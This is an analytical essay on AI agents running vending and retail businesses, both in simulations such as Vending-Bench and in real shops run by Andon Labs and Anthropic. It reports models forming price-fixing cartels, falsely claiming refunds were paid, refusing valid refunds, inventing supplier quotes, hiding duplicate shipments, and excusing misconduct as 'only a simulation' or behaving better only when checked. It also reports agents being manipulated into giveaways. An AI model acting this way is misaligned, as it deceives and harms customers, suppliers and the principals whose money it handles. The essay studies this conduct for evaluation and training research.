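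Opus 4.8 did this less often than earlier Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With only 12 runs each, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten if the two models colluded equally often. Fable 5 was also the only model to start a cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it sent far more emails to the other agents than Opus 4.8 did. In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and unethical "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement as "market stabilization".

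Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, so collusion isn't a fixed feature of the Claude models.

Vending Times (2026) counted 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke while competing with GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke two, and Kimi K3, which broke one. Both Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* put this beside Opus 5's average balance of $11,182, but that balance comes from the solo runs, where there are no other agents to make agreements with. In the Arena round, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, as the Japanese site TechFeed reports. It's also unclear how bad the breaches were. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and customers pay less when an agent breaks a pact like that.

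Customers in Vending-Bench 2 can demand refunds at any time. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a research model called Mythos Preview sometimes said they had paid refunds when they hadn't. Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to a refund, Opus 5.5 refused refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Grok also wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from the suppliers that sent them.

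### Whether honesty costs money

Most of the details in the post on Opus 4.8 don't suggest a trade-off between alignment and performance, despite its subtitle, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Opus 4.8 made mistakes that an honest owner could have avoided. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales stopped.

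It also paid suppliers about twice the prices Opus 4.7 had negotiated, and some of that gap might come from refusing to bluff. But Andon Labs found that the model did much better with its reasoning effort set to "High" instead of "Max". Andon Labs attributes this to the model writing so much at "Max" that it kept having to compress its own memory. If a setting like that changes the score so much, the lower balance is weak evidence of how much profit the model lost by being honest.

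The ranking doesn't show a trade-off either. GPT-6 Astra never lied, by Andon Labs' account, and finished $1,087 ahead of GPT-6 Sol, which did lie. Fable 5 took part in more cartels than Opus 4.8 and lost to it in the Arena. Agents could also make much more profit without deceiving anybody. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance.

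Comparing different models can't measure how much a lie adds to the final balance, because the models differ in many other ways. The soda price that a supplier matched is better evidence, since the lie clearly lowered the price. Measuring the effect properly would require running the same model many times, with and without permission to invent quotes, and comparing the balances.

### Why they did it

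The simplest explanation is that the balance leaves out honesty. Each refund lowers the score by a few dollars, but a false quote carries no penalty and may bring in a discount. Customers, suppliers and rivals affect the score only through the money they pay or charge, so an agent that optimizes only the score has no reason to treat them well unless bad treatment reduces its sales.

A second explanation is that the models did as they were told. Under the prompt, the agent is judged only on its bank balance. The report about Opus 4.6 carried by Radio Royal quotes a stronger instruction, "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year of operation". A person given that instruction in a game might bluff too, and many human buyers falsely tell suppliers that they have a better offer.

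I don't think the prompt can be the whole explanation. Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 all had the goal of making as much money as possible, but two of them lied and one didn't, so whatever made the difference was in the models before the test started. Andon Labs thinks that training environments which reward bad behaviour are responsible, but it tested finished models, and the posts offer no direct evidence about their training. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only days before the Arena results came out. That description and the results could both be accurate if profit-seeking in a long simulation brings out conduct that other tests don't.

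The models often know that they are in a simulation, and some of them use this as an excuse, so an agent that cheats a simulated customer might not cheat a real one. But Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 tended to turn down collusion to avoid punishment, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned it down on ethical grounds. If that reading of Opus 4.8's reasoning is right, the model might collude when it expected nobody to check.

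The other complication is that the suppliers are language models too. Chen and colleagues point out that such a supplier can reward promises that no real business would believe. That may make lying more profitable in Vending-Bench than in a real wholesale market, where suppliers know roughly what their competitors charge. Partly for this reason, fixed rules decide nearly all outcomes in CEO-Bench.

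The posts also quote striking passages from runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages, usually without reporting what share of a model's emails contained lies. They show that the conduct occurs in several models from three developers, but they are weak evidence of how often.

### If developers trained on the balance

All of these results are evaluations. The models were given the balance as their goal and worked toward it for a simulated year, but the score they received didn't change them. None of the four benchmark papers reports training an agent on its final balance. But Shi and colleagues list a related test, *StoreBench*, whose title includes the phrase "evaluating and training autonomous operator agents".

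The earlier training arithmetic shows why training on the final balance would worry me. Suppose a developer has an agent run the business eight times. In six honest runs it ends with $9,000, and in two runs it invents quotes, gets better prices and ends with $10,000. The average is $9,250, so each dishonest run is $750 above it and each honest run is $250 below. The update makes everything the agent did in the two dishonest runs more likely, including inventing quotes. A prompt that asks for profit still lets the model draw on its other habits, but this update would weaken those habits whenever they reduced profit.

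In practice the training signal would be weak and expensive. Opus 5's leaderboard entry has a margin of $2,094 either way, so ordinary variation between runs could easily hide the gain from one successful lie or one good decision about stock. Training would need many groups of runs to pick up either effect. At Andon Labs' listed fees, one group of eight runs would cost $832 with GPT-6 Sol and $6,480 with Astra. A developer would pay less for its own model, but simulating a year of trading would still take a lot of computing to produce one number. Shorter simulated businesses would be cheaper, but they would bring back the problem of investments that pay off after the run has ended.

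A developer could also charge the agent for misconduct. AutoVend already does this for one kind, charging the agent 1,000 yuan for each expired product it sells, far more than a drink or snack could bring in. Unpaid refunds could count as debts. An agent that ends with $9,000 in the bank and $400 of valid refunds outstanding would score $8,600, the same as if it had paid them, and a small surcharge would make refusing a refund score lower than paying it.

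Invented quotes are harder to detect, but a simulated market, unlike a real one, records every price that suppliers have given the agent, so a program could compare those records with what the agent tells the next supplier. The program would have to read the emails as well as the accounts, and make the same allowance for honest mistakes that Andon Labs makes. Price-fixing would probably be the hardest to detect, because two agents can keep their prices high without writing to each other about it.

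## From simulated money to real money

A developer who trains an agent on simulated budgets hopes that it will later be careful with real ones. That hope depends on three premises:

1. Budget training teaches the agent restraint, meaning a general habit of fitting its spending to whatever limit it has, and not a trick that works in one environment.
2. The agent behaves the same way when the money is real.
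3. Restraint under a limit amounts to care with the principal's money.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. An agent might learn a general habit in the simulator and drop it outside. Or it might keep the habit in a real café and stay within every limit, but still buy a storeroom's worth of unneeded rubber gloves.

### A habit or a trick

The evidence that agents learn a general habit is fairly good but limited. Lamb and colleagues' agents kept much of their restraint when given budgets and tasks they had not trained on, including personal-assistant scenarios.

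In all those tests, though, the agent read its balance after every turn, and a run lasted a few dozen steps at most. A real shop runs for months, and the agent sees its balance only if a developer has written software to show it. Old purchases also drop out of the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once.

Andon Labs ran into this problem at a café it opened in Stockholm in April 2026. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, ordered the stock and managed the human baristas. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits among its orders, for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected the cause was the context window, because Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it. According to PYMNTS's *Inside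 a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, company co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC News that its earlier vending agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy.

An agent can lose track of a rule just as it can lose track of a purchase. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. If the principal had told Luna in the first week to ask before any order over $200, Luna could have lost track of that instruction too. Even an agent with excellent restraint would then overspend without knowing it.

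An agent's success over 40 steps is weak evidence of how it would perform over a year in business, unless software outside the model keeps showing it the accounts and the rules. To get better evidence, developers could state the spending limit once, in an email near the start of a long run, switch off the balance message and count how often the agent still complies.

### Whether the agent can tell the money is simulated

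A real purchase and a simulated one can look the same to a language model, since each is a command followed by a line of text with an order number. If the simulation is realistic enough, the model has no basis for treating the two differently. Developers keep making simulations more realistic. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs drew on its real deployments and added dishonest suppliers and late deliveries.

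Models can still notice that they are in a simulation. While running its simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time" and called the end-of-year notification "the simulation", according to Claude World. Andon Labs' researchers thought the model had likely realized it was in a simulation, and said that AI models are known to misbehave when they believe this, Radio Royal reports. Anthropic included the vending results in the Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and Inc. took them as a sign of what AI could soon do in business. But if the model bluffed suppliers because it thought they were simulated, its balance is a poor guide to how much it would earn or how it would behave with real suppliers.

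A little algebra shows when this matters for spending. Suppose an agent takes the money to be simulated in a share $q_T$ of test episodes and a share $q_D$ of real ones. It breaks its limit at rate $s$ when it takes the money to be simulated and at rate $r$ when it takes it to be real. The rate in testing minus the rate in real use is then

$$\big(q_T s + (1-q_T)r\big) - \big(q_D s + (1-q_D)r\big) = (q_T - q_D)(s - r).$$

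The test is accurate if the agent can't tell the two situations apart ($q_T = q_D$) or if it behaves the same in both ($s = r$). The table shows two invented agents that meet neither condition. Both take the money to be simulated in 90 percent of tests and 10 percent of real episodes.

| Agent | Breaks limit if it thinks money is simulated | Breaks limit if it thinks money is real | Rate in testing | Rate in real use |
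|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful mainly in simulations | 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| Careful mainly with real money | 10% | 2% | 9.2% | 2.8% |

Andon Labs' remark about misbehaviour suggests an agent like the one in the bottom row. If so, the same models would behave better in a real market than they did in Vending-Bench, where they lied and formed cartels. Budget training could produce the agent in the top row, because rewards come only from simulated episodes. An agent that keeps to its limits everywhere gets the same reward as one that keeps to them only when a task resembles its training.

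An agent can also make the opposite mistake and take a real business for a staged one. In the first real-money shop that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, the products and customers were real, but the email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent also thought it was emailing customers when it was messaging them on Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) acknowledges that the agent discovered some of these deceptions. For about a day, the agent claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, but an agent that has found out its email is fake has some reason to wonder whether its money is real.

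Luna seems not to doubt that its shop is real. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in its name 13 days after the shop opened, describes sellers who stop replying and says that novelty alone won't sustain a three-year lease. This is weak evidence, because a model would probably write much the same about a simulated shop if its prompt mentioned a lease.

Evaluators could measure the effect more directly by running the same agent in the same simulated shop and telling it, in half the runs, that every purchase is charged to a real customer's card. A difference in overspending between the two halves would be evidence against transfer. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence for transfer, because the agent might not believe what it was told. Nobody seems to have published this test for spending.

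### A fridge with a bankruptcy rule

Staying within a limit protects a principal from the worst outcome, since an agent that never spends more than $500 can't lose $5,000. But a business can lose money steadily without breaking a limit, as Anthropic's shop did.

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. In its system prompt, the model's standing instructions, Claudius was the owner of a vending machine, with a starting balance and the goal of making a profit. The prompt included the line "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0" and a warning against orders much bigger than the machine and its storage could hold. Claudius could ask Andon Labs questions for free but had to pay an hourly fee for physical work such as restocking.

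So Claudius had a profit goal and a bankruptcy rule, but only as words in a prompt. Anthropic had not trained it on either. It lost money in several ways:

- It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, without checking what they cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying a batch of metal cubes to sell at a loss.
- Employees talked it into discount codes, into lowering prices it had already quoted, and into giving away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.
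- It offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes and brought them back within days.
- It told customers for a time to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.
- One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

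A spending limit would have prevented almost none of these mistakes. Discounts don't go through a payment check because they are money the shop never receives, and the $85 lost on the Irn-Bru doesn't appear in the accounts at all. A final-balance score would have been lower because of every one of these mistakes. Anthropic suggested reinforcement learning as a longer-term remedy, rewarding sound business decisions and discouraging the sale of metal at a loss.

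Anthropic guessed that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too ready to agree to requests. If that is right, the agent was being generous to customers with its principal's money, and training in a simulated shop where nobody begs for a discount would not correct it. To correct it, the simulated customers would have to plead, flatter and complain, and the score would have to count what the agent gave away.

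### Why the second phase can't settle the cause

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that Claudius later became good at finding items, setting prices that left a margin and completing sales, and that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. No one trained a model to be a shopkeeper for this phase either.

Anthropic changed a great deal between the two phases and during the second:

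- Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and the instructions were new.
- Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before it ordered.
- The inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item.
- The prompt made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third designed T-shirts and other branded goods.
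- The business expanded to New York and London, and Andon Labs bought a laser machine for engraving the cubes.
- The customers, by Anthropic's account, got tired of pressing for deals.

Any of these, alone or together, could have produced the better results. The losses might have stopped with a smarter model using the old tools, or with the old model once it could see what it had paid for a cube. Even if Claudius had not improved, it would have lost less money to customers who had given up asking for discounts.

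Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes and thinks the chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped little. The numbers support that doubt. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It denied over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. These are before-and-after counts, so they are as uncertain as the rest. With machines in three cities, Anthropic could have introduced the compulsory checks in London first and compared its weekly margins with New York's, although differences between the offices could also affect the results.

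The improvements did not hold up against determined customers. Anthropic gave both versions of the setup to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reports. The business finished more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS, so the starting balance did not cap the loss.

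Lukas Petersson is now content with the machine at Anthropic. A year after its first phase, he told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better". His company also wants others to use its agents, and in September 2026 it launched Pion, a platform on which agents run real businesses. In the launch post, which appears in French in *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, the company concedes that simulations such as Vending-Bench give an incomplete picture of how models behave in the real world.

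### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents larger sums. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had to open a shop for less than $100,000 and turn a profit, using a corporate credit card. The founders didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that they wanted to find out what Luna can't handle and use this to improve their tests.

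| Business | Model | Starting money | Later balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Fable 5 | $100,000 | About $60,000 after five months |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Gemini 3.1 Pro, later GPT-5.5 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) | 18,486 kronor after under three months |

The San Francisco figures come from etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) and the Stockholm ones from Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Much of the loss doesn't reflect how carefully the agents spent, because any new shop would have had to pay rent and wages. The balances may also leave out some costs. Andon Market took in about $20,000 and its balance fell by about $40,000, so it paid out about $60,000. Five months of rent at $7,500 comes to $37,500, and the bill for running the AI was about $20,000. That leaves $2,500 for furniture, stock and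 staff, which can't be enough. If Andon Labs pays the AI bill from another account, the real loss is nearer $60,000 than $40,000. A score based on a real business's final balance therefore depends on which bills are paid from its account.

Some decisions were clearly poor. Luna priced a book at $48 that normally sells for $25. Willison (2026), drawing on Andon Labs' own account, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and then 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Mona could afford each order at the time.

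### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained matched agents on different money formulations, such as a graded limit, a penalty and a final balance, and then tested them with real money. The shops can't substitute for such a study, because nobody trained their agents on any of these formulations and the businesses differed in almost every way.

The closest comparison is the café's change of model. Mona spent about $38,000 against $9,000 of revenue under Gemini 3.1 Pro, and began to cut orders after Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. The premises, the staff and the use of real money stayed the same, which is more than most comparisons offer. But GPT-5.5 took over a business that had already paid its opening costs, had little money left and had a large stock of napkins, so almost any manager would have ordered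 less. Even without these differences, the comparison would have been between two models from different companies, whose training differs in far more than its treatment of money.

A proper test wouldn't have to be expensive. If one agent breaks its stated limit in 2 percent of purchases and another in 6 percent, it takes about 380 purchases from each to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. In April 2026, Anthropic ran an experimental marketplace where Claude bought and sold employees' belongings for real money. The 186 deals totaled about $4,000, or roughly $22 each. At that price, testing two agents would cost about $16,000, less than half of what Andon Market's account lost in five months. The cards would have to allow more than the stated limits so that the agents could exceed those limits.

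### Behind a real card

A principal doesn't have to trust an agent's training alone, because real payment systems come with controls of their own.

| Control | What it prevents | What still depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Card limit | Payments above a set amount | Keeping to a lower limit the principal stated, and choosing well beneath it |
| Prepaid balance | Losing more than the amount loaded | Making the money last until the job is done |
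| Confirmation by a person | Purchases that person would reject | Describing the purchase and its full cost correctly |
| No payment tool | Any purchase a person doesn't carry out | Prices, discounts and promises to customers |

Anthropic chose the strictest of these for phase two of Project Vend. Claudius had no payment interface, so it had to go to a human before it bought anything. This did not limit what Claudius could agree to. An engineer proposed a contract for 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour Cash suggested $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. If the market price had reached $1 a pound in January, the shop would have owed $140 without buying any onions. A colleague stopped the deal by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

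Card limits also fail to cap the total cost of long contracts. Swedish companies often identify people through BankID, a digital identity that an AI can't obtain. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Mona therefore signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with the supplier Vattenfall instead of looking for the cheapest one. If a contract like that cost $300 a month, a card with a $500 limit would approve every payment, and the total would come to $10,800. For an agent like Mona, the habit of asking before it commits the principal to anything matters more than staying under a spending limit.

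Confirmation works only if the person can judge the purchase. The agent has to give the right total, which Operator failed to do with Fowler's eggs. Even with accurate figures, people may not notice a bad deal. Anthropic ran four versions of its marketplace side by side, and participants did not notice the difference in performance between them. A principal who can't tell that an agent bargained badly will approve its purchases, so here too the quality of the spending depends on the agent.

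The restraint an agent learns from budgets is most useful when the stated limit is lower than the card's, as with the $100 limit on a $500 card. The other habits in the table need separate training that rewards the agent for reporting an honest total, refusing a customer's plea and stopping when the money won't cover the job.

Andon Labs also monitors Luna in its San Francisco shop. Software continually compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in through Slack. This can catch a forbidden purchase soon after it happens, or perhaps before. It is less likely to catch a purchase like 120 eggs for a café with no stove, because few people would think to write a rule against it.
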